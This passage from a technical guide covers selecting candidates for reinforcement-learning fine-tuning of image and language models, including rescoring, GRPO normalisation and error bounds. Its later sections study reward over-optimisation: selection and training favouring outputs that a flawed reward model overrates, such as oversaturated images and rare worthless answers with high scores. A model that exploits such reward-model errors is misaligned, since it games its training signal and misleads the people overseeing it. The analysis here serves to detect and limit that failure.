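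Their remedy is to pair the highest-scoring output in the whole pool with the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though for normal scores it averages μ − 1.16σ. Judging by the table, the difference matters little. With this rule, all four models they tested improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one after 100.

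The earlier *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) also paired the best output with the worst, but used the pairs to train a new reward model. It used an existing preference model to pick the best and worst of 64 outputs, then added these pairs to human comparisons in the training data. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 70.9% to 72.5%. With pools of only two, accuracy instead fell to 70.2%, because the preference model had to label even close pairs and often got them wrong.

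They prove that if the preference model's probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, the probability that the best-and-worst pair has the correct label approaches at least 1 − 2ε as the pool grows. The result assumes the language model can produce pairs for which the true preference is practically certain. It also covers only whether the label is correct. A good summary paired with gibberish would be correctly labeled but might teach the reward model very little.

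Pace and colleagues saw no decline up to a pool of 64, the largest they tried. But their results improved when they removed the pairs the language model was least likely to generate, which suggests that very unusual outputs were unhelpful in their case too.

The decline with DPO doesn't mean that Sol-RL should use smaller pools. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest 12 of 96 candidates average 1.6σ below the mean, while the lowest of 400 averages 3σ below. Keeping several candidates from each end already limits the influence of any single outlier.

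### Why selecting across prompts is different

All of these rules compare candidates for the same prompt. Some data filters instead put the outputs for many prompts into one list and keep the highest-scoring share. An offset shared by all of one prompt's candidates doesn't affect comparisons within that prompt, but it can change which outputs these filters keep.

Suppose two portraits have full scores of 5 and 6, and two street scenes have full scores of 7 and 8. If rough versions of the street scenes lose 3 points and the portraits lose nothing, the screening scores are 5 and 6 for the portraits and 4 and 5 for the street scenes. The order within each prompt is still correct, but a portrait now has the highest score overall. When selecting across prompts, Δ has to include this offset.

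Subtracting each prompt's average score to address this problem also removes real differences in quality between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, using six reward models to select the top 30%. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the average score of separate reference responses to each prompt left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average ratings of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

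They also found that the reward model with the best within-prompt ranking was not the best at selecting across prompts. One version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to match the average human rating for each prompt, and another was trained without that target. The version with the target ranked 75.3% of within-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the other, but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.118 higher.

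Reinforcement learning usually needs contrast within each prompt, so there is less reason to combine candidates from different prompts in one list. Xu and colleagues warn that applying their maximum-variance rule to all prompts at once could fill the kept set with answers to a few prompts of extreme difficulty. They suggest selecting within each prompt first, then balancing the numbers across prompts. For choosing prompts to skip, the observed gap between a prompt's best and worst scores is a safer guide than the scores, because an offset shared by all of the prompt's scores doesn't change the gap.

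### A procedure for choosing

1. Time generation and the update separately. If the update takes most of the time, generate finished candidates and select from those, because a quick screen would save little.
2. Set K as high as the memory and time for an update comfortably allow. The GSM8K results suggest caution with a K of 4 or less, though other tasks may need more.
3. If generation takes most of the time, choose a screen. Rough images from the same seeds suit deterministic image samplers. For text and for samplers that add noise at each step, stopping candidates partway is usually more practical.
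4. Measure the screen on complete pools of finished candidates, at several possible checkpoints or quality settings. Use correlations within each prompt, and choose the earliest checkpoint that still retains most of the expected gap.
5. For several values of N, multiply the expected mean gap by the screen's correlation and divide by the time per iteration, as in the FLUX.1 table. Choose the smallest N that comes within a few percent of the best. Starting values of two to four times K are reasonable without a quick screen.
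6. For GRPO, use the maximum-variance rule or keep equal numbers from each end. With pass/fail rewards, aim for equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. For DPO, pair the highest-scoring of N with the lowest-scoring of five.
7. Select within each prompt, and skip prompts whose observed gap is no larger than 2Δ, since the screen may have reversed their best and worst candidates.
8. Compare a short training run with one that keeps K random candidates, giving both the same amount of time. If the selected candidates don't produce a better model, use a smaller pool or a more accurate screen.

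## Rescoring the kept candidates and computing the update

After selection, the engineer must choose which scores to use as rewards in the update. The screening scores are already available, but selection biases them in a predictable direction.

### Why the winners' scores are too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average, but choosing that option loses nothing because all three are worth the same.

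The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In a later correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. It is therefore largest among options with similar true values, which are common in large pools.

Screening likewise tends to pick a top candidate whose score is too high and a bottom candidate whose score is too low. Among candidates A to F, the score that made E the best pick was 1 point too high, and the score that made B the worst pick was 1.2 points too low. For normal scores with independent errors, the expected full score is ρ² times as far from the mean as the screening score. At Sol-RL's ρ of about 0.93, the gap between the best and worst picks is therefore about 15% larger in screening scores than in full scores, on average. In a pool of 96, the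 screening scores are too extreme by about 0.35σ at each end, roughly twice the reduction in the full-score gap at that end from picking the wrong candidates.

Multiplying each score's distance from the mean by ρ² removes the inflation. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that, in the normal case, estimates corrected this way stay unbiased even after selection. If the full scores aren't normal but the errors are, Tweedie's formula can replace the fixed factor:

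Expected full score = R̃ + s² × (slope of log p at R̃)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and p is the probability density of the screening scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023), which covers genetic studies, points out that the formula doesn't require knowing how the true values are distributed. An engineer can estimate p from the screening scores alone, but few scores fall at the ends, where the correction matters most.

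These corrections help estimate the gap, but the ρ² factor has no effect on a GRPO update, because shrinking every score in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Shrinking changes the update only if the factor differs between candidates, as it does when some scores are noisier than others.

### What a second score repairs

A kept candidate's new score isn't inflated, because the error in that score played no part in the selection. Averaging it with the old score would keep half of the inflation, so the new score should replace the old one. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* (2025) describes a similar method in genetics, which picks promising gene variants using one part of a sample and estimates their effects from the rest.

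The second score also must not repeat the first score's error. Running the same reward model on the same rough image usually gives the same score, with the same error. Sol-RL avoids this by regenerating the kept candidates as finished images, whose scores have no screening error.

The table shows the effect on candidates A to F when training keeps two from each end.

| Candidate | Screening score | Advantage from screening scores | Full score | Advantage from full scores |
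|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8.0 | +1.10 | 7 | +0.73 |
| F | 7.5 | +0.89 | 8 | +1.15 |
| A | 3.2 | −0.91 | 2 | −1.36 |
| B | 2.8 | −1.08 | 4 | −0.52 |

After rescoring, the update encourages F most and discourages A most. If it used the screening scores as rewards, it would penalize B about twice as much as it should.

Rescoring also corrects pairs that the screen has reversed. In the earlier example, the screen ranked a candidate with a full score of 0.41 above one with a full score of 0.60. With the full scores as rewards, the update favors the 0.60 candidate, and the only remaining problem is that the gap is small.

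But rescoring can't bring back discarded candidates. If training had kept only E and B, rescoring would give them their correct rewards of 7 and 4, but F and A would still be missing. It also can't correct an error that the reward model repeats, such as the undeserved credit for F's glossy finish.

### What a larger gap does in GRPO

With two candidates, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the sign of the reward difference affects them (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). A larger gap helps by making that sign more reliable.

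Suppose the true reward gap is 0.02 for one pair of candidates and 0.20 for another. Each measured reward has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02, perhaps because the scorer is a judge model whose scores vary between calls.

| | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rewards are in the right order | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| Better candidate's average advantage, with division | +0.52 | +1.00 |
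| Better candidate's average advantage, without division | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Typical error in the advantage, without division | 0.014 | 0.014 |

With division, a gap ten times as large only about doubles the average advantage. But about a quarter of the pairs with the small gap push the model in the wrong direction at full strength.

In larger groups, noise can also change the size of each advantage. Suppose a group has 12 good and 12 bad candidates, with the same gaps and noise. With a gap of 0.02, about 80% of the variance in the rewards is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales this noise up along with the signal. With a gap of 0.20, noise makes up 4% of the variance. In a related result, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with this division, the lower bound on the gradient's squared error is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

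The same reasoning applies to selecting from a larger pool. Keeping the top and bottom 12 of 96 candidates, instead of 24 unselected ones, roughly doubles the mean gap, as calculated earlier. The standard deviation of the kept rewards also rises, so the mean absolute advantage increases only from about 0.8 to 0.97. The main benefit is that the same scoring noise is small compared with the differences between candidates.

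A single badly wrong reward can undo this benefit. If candidate A's full score of 2 were recorded as 50, the advantages of E, F, A and B would be −0.54, −0.49, +1.73 and −0.70. Training would discourage the two best candidates and strongly encourage A, the worst. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that as one error grows, the differences between all the other advantages shrink toward zero. A screen that selects extreme scores is especially likely to pick candidates with badly wrong rewards, which is another reason to rescore the ones it keeps.

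### Training without the division

Dr. GRPO, a common variant, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The pair with the gap of 0.20 then has ten times the influence of the other, and the noise in both is the same size. A prompt's influence now depends on the scale of its rewards, so a few prompts with unusually wide gaps can dominate a batch.

Experiments support both choices. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents on long tasks that they rarely completed, with a small extra reward for intermediate steps. When every attempt at a task failed, all the variation in reward came from the small reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full strength. This division alone caused otherwise harmless training to fail catastrophically.

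Removing the division can also cause failures. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of its outputs had the correct format with the division and none did without it, while accuracy barely changed. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that dividing can speed up convergence by adapting the step size to each prompt, but they found no clear difference between the variants on models with 7 billion parameters.

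DPO's loss doesn't include reward scores, so rescoring a pair changes the update only if it reverses the label. Both pairs in the example would count equally, even though 24% of the labels would be wrong for gaps of 0.02 and almost none for gaps of 0.20.

### When image scores are almost equal

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that dividing by a tiny standard deviation causes over-optimisation in image training. This division turns nearly equal scores into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became oversaturated. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark.

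Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A model compares every pair among the eight images for a prompt, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Another experiment calculated win rates from the ordinary UnifiedReward scores, to separate the effect of using win rates from that of using a different reward model.

| Training reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
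| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model, with 10% of comparisons flipped | 67.92 |

On UniGenBench, which tests whether images match detailed prompts, switching from scores to win rates gained only 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise model gained another 5.14. Wang and colleagues also report that win rates computed from the ordinary scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images.

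However, those win rates don't stop tiny differences from being amplified. With eight images and no ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best image always has an advantage of 1.53, whether its score is ahead by 0.001 or by 1. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers, which may explain the improvement. The pairwise model probably helps because it judges close pairs more accurately.

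The test with flipped comparisons shows that random mistakes do limited harm, but not what happens if the pairwise model consistently favours the wrong kind of image. Pairwise comparison is also slower than ordinary scoring. A training step takes 7 seconds instead of 3 for groups of 8, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16. It therefore suits the kept set of 24 images, which has 276 pairs, better than the pool of 96, which has 4,560.

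### Reward variance and the speed of learning

For pass/fail rewards, the spread of the rewards limits the size of the update even with division. If a share p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ, and each wrong one has −p/σ. The average size of an advantage is therefore

2p(1 − p) / σ = 2σ

If no single answer can change the model's parameters by more than M per unit of advantage, the whole gradient can't exceed 2Mσ. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* proves this for rewards of +1 and −1, where σ is twice as large and the limit is Mσ. The limit is highest when half the answers are correct, and about half as high when only 1 in 16 is correct.

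The paper's method, VIGOR, uses this result to decide which prompts get more answers. It starts with two answers per prompt, then keeps the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance and doubles the number of new answers for those. It repeats this and stops after four rounds of generation in total. On mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model reached the target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer answers.

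The theorem supports keeping a balance of correct and wrong answers, as the maximum-variance rule does. It gives no reason to choose candidates whose continuous scores are further apart, because the division cancels the absolute size of the gaps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied continuous rewards without the division. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

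(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A gap one tenth as large gives one hundredth of the variance, which makes this minimum about 4.6 times as long. The gradient is small when the variance is low, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly, so the model stays in a flat region for a long time.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model to stand in for human judgement. One of the training rewards ranked every pair correctly but gave compressed scores. The language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards whose scores were more spread out. After one epoch, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few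 reward models, one of them deliberately compressed, so their exact values are uncertain.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, even if its scores are close together. A screening score therefore only has to rank candidates well, while a reward used for training without division also needs enough spread. Their theorem about variance covers everything the model might generate, so it doesn't directly show how much selecting a wider gap speeds up learning.

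### Correcting for a noisy checker

If a checker's error rates are known, a formula can correct its verdicts on average. Let a be the share of wrong answers that it passes and b the share of correct answers that it fails. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

For a checker with a = 5% and b = 10%, the formula changes the reward for a pass to 1.12 and the reward for a fail to −0.06. Correct answers then have an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The formula can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong.

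The correction also has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker's verdicts would have. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that comes from checker errors. If half the answers to a prompt are correct, this lowers the expected variance from about 0.35 to the true 0.25, which makes the advantages about 17% larger.

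Error rates for two reward models were estimated on a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, using known correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones. One model passed 22% of wrong answers and failed 32% of correct ones. The other, AceMath, passed only 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of correct ones. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for a small Llama model trained with AceMath. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

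The Dr. GRPO results may come from a stronger update rather than from removing bias. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift by a, and the experiments use the same a and b for every prompt. The correction therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. Weakening that penalty and raising the learning rate could do the same. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on perfect verdicts. Removing bias can't explain why the corrected model did better than one trained without errors, but a stronger update could.

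With GRPO and the first reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the formula alone and 79.1% with the full method, which adjusts the standard deviation. The first two should produce identical advantages, so the 3.7-point difference between them is probably chance. The full method's gain of 2.6 points over no correction is smaller than that, so it could also be chance.

Selection also changes the checker's error rates. In the earlier example, a = 5%, b = 10% and 2% of answers are correct. If training keeps equal numbers of passes and fails, the checker has passed about 42% of the kept wrong answers and failed only 0.8% of the kept correct ones. An engineer who combines selection with this correction should therefore estimate the rates on kept answers.

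### Extremes change the objective

Ordinary policy-gradient training aims to raise the model's average reward. GRPO's division already alters this objective by changing how much each prompt counts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the expected update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. Training only on the best and worst candidates changes the objective again, even with perfect scores.

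Suppose training gives an advantage of +1 to the top eighth of a very large pool, −1 to the bottom eighth, and discards everything else. At each update, the model is then learning to increase

P(R > upper cutoff) − P(R < lower cutoff)

where the cutoffs are the scores that separate the two groups from the middle. If the cutoffs are 3 and 7, a change that improves many images from 5 to 6 raises the average reward but leaves this objective unchanged. Training would instead favour a change that moves a few images from 6.9 to 7.1. GRPO's actual advantages also depend on how extreme each score is, but the middle of the pool still has no direct influence.

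Random selection can avoid this bias if every candidate has some chance of being kept and each kept candidate's weight is divided by its chance of being kept. Keeping only the top and bottom gives the middle candidates no chance, so no weighting of the kept candidates can recover the original objective.

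## What the bound says about errors in the reward model

Rescoring can't correct the reward model's own mistakes. If the model gives candidate F an 8 when careful judges would give it a 5, the 4Δ bound still counts the 8 as correct. The bound covers such mistakes only if the screening score is compared with the target reward U instead of the full score R.

### Adding the two errors

Suppose that for every candidate, R̃ is within Δ of R, and R is within η of U. Then R̃ is within Δ + η of U, and the earlier proof works with U in place of R. If "real best" now means the candidate with the highest target reward,

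U(picked best) ≥ R̃(picked best) − (Δ + η)

≥ R̃(real best) − (Δ + η)

≥ U(real best) − 2(Δ + η)

The same steps with the signs reversed show that the picked worst is at most 2(Δ + η) above the real worst. Subtracting gives

retained target gap ≥ full target gap − 4(Δ + η)

Judges and reward models rarely use the same scale, so an engineer first has to convert the reward model's scores into predicted judge ratings with an increasing function. An offset shared by all the candidates for a prompt is harmless here too.

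If the judges agree with the reward model about every candidate except F, the target rewards of A to F are 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 5, and the full target gap is 5. Perfect screening would pick F as the best and A as the worst, which leaves a gap of 3. The reward-model errors are 3 for F and 0 for the rest, so η is 1.5 after removing the offset. The bound then guarantees a gap of only 5 − 6 = −1, so one glossy image is enough to make it useless for this pool. The noisy screen also leaves a gap of 3, because its errors happen to put E, which has the highest target reward, ahead of F.

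Better screening can remove only part of the worst-case loss in the combined bound. If η is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, that loss is 2.4, and eliminating screening error would lower it to 2.0.

### How far a larger pool can lower the target reward

The picked best is never more than 2(Δ + η) below the best candidate in its pool. Adding candidates can't lower the highest target reward in the pool, so for any two pool sizes with N₂ larger than N₁,

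E[U(picked from N₂)] ≥ E[highest U among N₂] − 2(Δ + η)

≥ E[highest U among N₁] − 2(Δ + η)

≥ E[U(picked from N₁)] − 2(Δ + η)

Enlarging the pool therefore can't lower the expected target reward of the pick by more than 2(Δ + η).

Similarly, if a training update raises the model's average full score, its average target reward can fall by at most 2η, because the two averages are within η of each other both before and after the update. This requires η to bound the difference between the two scores on everything the updated model generates as well.

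A large fall therefore requires large errors somewhere. If judges rate the picks from small pools at 7 on average and those from large pools at 4, at least one candidate must have a combined error of 1.5 or more. But large errors don't always cause a fall, because a reward model that greatly overrates the best output still picks it.

With pass/fail targets, the guarantee is vacuous if any wrong answer scores at least as high as a correct one. The wrong answer's score is at most η and the correct answer's score is at least 1 − η, so η must be at least 1/2. The permitted fall of 2η is then at least 1, the full range of the reward.

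### One bad output in a thousand

A small η is rarely available, because reward models are trained to be right on average over a set of examples, which doesn't limit their error on outputs unlike those examples. Testing can't establish a limit either, because there are too many possible inputs to check. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ for the reward models it studied.

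Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a target reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The other outputs have target rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the model scores them exactly. Its mean squared error is 0.001, and it ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, far better than any of the image reward models described earlier. But η is 1 without adjusting for an offset.

| Pool size, N | Chance that the pool contains a worthless output | Average score of the pick | Average target reward of the pick |
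|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 96 | 9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 33% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The score keeps rising as N grows, but the target reward peaks at N = 31. With 1,000 candidates, the selected output is worse on average than a single random output.

The opposite error is an excellent output, with a target reward of 1, that gets a score of 0, below everything else. It might be a correct answer in a format that was rare in the reward model's training data. Best-of-N is barely affected because it never picks this output. A method that keeps both the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates picks it as the worst and trains the model to avoid it. If each of the two errors affects one output in 1,000, about 17% of pools of 96 contain at least one of them. About 0.8% contain both, and in those pools the target gap between the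 "best" and the "worst" is −1.

Training can make worthless outputs with high scores more common, because each time one gets the highest score in its pool, the update makes similar outputs more likely. If their frequency rose from 0.1% to 1%, the share of pools of 96 containing at least one would rise from 9% to 62%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of the example. If a defect affects only the top share δ of scores, it changes the expected target reward of best-of-N by at most

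(range of the target reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

A defect in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000. They also use an exact formula for the pick. Let Q(u) be the average target reward of outputs whose score exceeds a share u of all outputs. Then

E[U(picked best)] = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

where u runs from 0 to 1. For N = 96, the top 1% of scores has 62% of the weight. The picked worst has the mirror-image weight, N(1 − u)^(N−1), so the expected target gap depends almost entirely on the two ends of Q. If Q never falls as u rises, a larger pool never hurts, whatever the errors on individual outputs.

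Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, to see how often Q falls at the top. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. This suggests that severe defects near the top are uncommon, but a pool of 32 would contain the one-in-1,000 output only 3% of the time. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool that produced it.

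### Guarantees from average error

Much of the theory starts from average error because only average error is easy to measure. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as in a single draw, because the rule can pick an output only if it is in the pool. The average absolute error of the picks is therefore at most N times the average for ordinary outputs. In the example, this bound is 96 × 0.001 = 0.096, close to the 9% of pools that go wrong.

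Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build on this idea. They measure *regret*, the amount by which the pick's expected target reward falls short of that of some better model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, and let R_max be the top of the reward scale. Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max × C × log(R_max / ε) / N + √(N ε²)

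C is the *coverage coefficient*, which measures how hard it is to find the better model's outputs by sampling from the original model. It is the ratio of the better model's probability for an output to the original model's, averaged over the better model's outputs. If the better model draws only from the best 5% of the original's outputs, C is 20.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output, but the second term rises because the pool is also more likely to contain an output with a large reward error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with R_max = 1, the two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). For C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, N is about 74.

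Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models best-of-N loses nearly as much as the second term, so a better proof couldn't shrink that term much. The most damaging error for a pool of N candidates affects about one output in N, so it appears in most pools, and its size is √(N ε²). For N = 96 and ε² = 0.001, the error is 0.31 on one output in 96.

They also show that even with the best choice of N, the regret can shrink no faster than ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule achieves ε. Making ε ten times smaller would cut the guaranteed regret of best-of-N by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. The difference disappears under *uniform coverage*, a stricter condition that limits the largest probability ratio instead of the average one. Pass/fail tasks meet this condition if the better model chooses evenly among the original model's correct answers, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N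 is close to optimal there.

These results concern a single pick. Keeping several candidates from each end dilutes a rare error. Let a be the average absolute difference between R̃ and U over the model's outputs. When training keeps k candidates from each end, the expected difference between the two groups' average target rewards falls by at most

2 × (N / k) × a

To prove this, we compare the picked top group with the real one. Candidates in both groups cancel out. The picked group has at least as high a total screening score, so its total target reward can be lower by at most the total absolute error of the remaining candidates. That is no more than the total absolute error of the whole pool, which averages Na. Dividing by k bounds the average loss per candidate at the top, and the same bound holds at the bottom.

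With the one-in-1,000 defect and a pool of 96, the limit is 0.192 when training keeps one candidate from each end and 0.016 when it keeps 12 from each end. The limit is much less useful for widespread noise. Under the normal model used earlier, Sol-RL's screening error alone averages about 0.31σ, so the worst-case loss is 5σ, which is more than the mean gap of 3.24σ.

### Judging by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They argue that average reward and squared error are both poor measures when the only evidence about quality is which of two outputs people prefer. For example, multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but doesn't change which candidates are picked.

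They use the *win rate* instead, the probability that the pick is better than a fresh output from the original model, with ties counting as half. Their measure of reward-model error, ε_pw, is essentially the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Compared with a better model, best-of-N loses at most a constant times

N × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + s(N / log(1/ε_pw))

where s(M) is the part of the better model's probability that exceeds M times the original model's. If the better model draws only from the original's best 5%, s(M) is zero once M reaches 20. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can guarantee a win rate that is better by more than a logarithmic factor, provided that best-of-N uses the right N.

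The two papers reach different conclusions because one measures mistakes by average reward and the other by win rate. The hardest cases for average reward involve rare outputs with very high rewards. Missing one of these can lower the average reward a lot but hardly affects the win rate, because a win over an ordinary output counts the same however large the margin. Win rate suits a chatbot that people compare with another chatbot, but it is much less suitable for a system with a few disastrous outputs, because a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one count as the same loss. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small ε_pw doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward.

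Neither measure removes over-optimisation. In the one-in-1,000 example, the pick's win rate falls from about 90% with 96 candidates to 37% with 1,000. Sriraman and Block stop this decline by picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the pool, so the error term no longer grows with N.

Real reward models are also far less accurate than the theory requires. If we ignore the unknown constant, the first term stays below 1 for a pool of 96 only if the reward model misorders fewer than about 0.16% of pairs. HPSv3 disagrees with the human choice on 23% of its test pairs. Disagreement among the annotators accounts for some of that 23%, but it would have to account for nearly all of it for the bound to apply.

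### Removing rare answers

For tasks with short final answers, the average error implies a limit on each answer's error. If the model gives an answer with probability p, that answer contributes p times its squared error to ε², so its error can't exceed ε/√p. With ε² = 0.001, the error on an answer that appears 5% of the time can be at most 0.14, while the error on one that appears 0.1% of the time can be as large as 1.

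*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to choose up to k answers, of which only the best counts. The rule groups identical answers, discards those below a minimum frequency, and keeps the k remaining answers with the highest scores. If there is a single best answer, the regret is at most the reward model's error on that answer plus a term proportional to √(C ε²/k), up to logarithms. This limit doesn't grow with N, whereas best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to √(N ε²/k). No rule can improve on the Best-of-Majority limit in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

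On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, best-of-N was right 83.6% of the time with 500 candidate answers per problem and one submitted answer. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the minimum frequency. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, scored 86.4%, so most of the improvement came from counting answers.

The rule needs a large pool, because even an answer that appears only once in a pool of 96 has a frequency of about 1%. For C = 20, k = 1 and ε² = 0.001, the theorem requires about 3,200 samples. The rule also can't help with images, since no two are identical and so all have the same frequency.

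### Limits based on distance from the original model

Another approach limits how far selection or training can move the model from its starting point. The usual measure is *KL divergence*, the average over the new model's outputs of

log(new probability / original probability)

Many training methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the corresponding bound. If the reward-model errors, R − U, all lie in an interval of width M, their average can change by at most

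M √(KL / 2)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity with range M differs between the two models by at most M times their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). So if the average score has risen, the average target reward can't have fallen by more than M√(KL/2).

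For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is an upper limit, although earlier papers had claimed it was the exact value. The limit is exact if outputs never repeat and scores never tie. The total variation distance then also has an exact formula, (1 − 1/N) × N^(−1/(N−1)), which gives the last column below.

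| Pool size, N | Limit on KL | Limit on the change in average error, from KL | Limit from the exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56M | 0.47M |
| 19 | 2.00 | 1.00M | 0.80M |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.01M | 0.81M |
| 96 | 3.57 | 1.34M | 0.94M |

If all errors lie in an interval of width M, their average can't change by more than M. The KL bound therefore adds no information from N = 20 onward, where the divergence limit passes 2 and the bound exceeds M. Keeping the top 12 of 96 candidates doesn't help much. It makes each output at most 8 times as likely, which limits the divergence to log 8, or 2.08, so the bound is still just above M.

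Even the exact distance gives 0.94M for a pool of 96. If the errors lie between −η and +η, then M = 2η and 0.94M is 1.88η, only slightly better than the limit of 2η proved earlier for perfect screening.

KL distance is a poor guide to the reward model's average error because it doesn't depend on where the errors are. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, of which the reward model overrates only the second. Raising the probability of the first to 0.7 moves the distribution a KL distance of 0.28 and lowers the average error. Raising the second to 0.4 instead moves it only 0.013 but increases the average error.

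### Errors with no useful limit

The KL bound also needs a finite M. Kwa and colleagues studied *heavy-tailed* errors, where the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. They proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence, with no improvement in the target reward. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

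For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ when t is large. Moving 1% of the model's probability to outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original model. Moving 0.01% to outputs that score above 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0024. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. A KL penalty that would prevent this change with normal scores does little to discourage it with heavy-tailed ones.

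The result for selection is less drastic. If the error is independent of the target reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average target reward of outputs above a score threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. Extreme scores then reflect only extreme errors, so selection becomes no better or worse than choosing at random. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and the target reward has no upper limit, the average target reward keeps rising instead. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern by comparing the two tails, and selection stays useful when the target reward has the heavier one.

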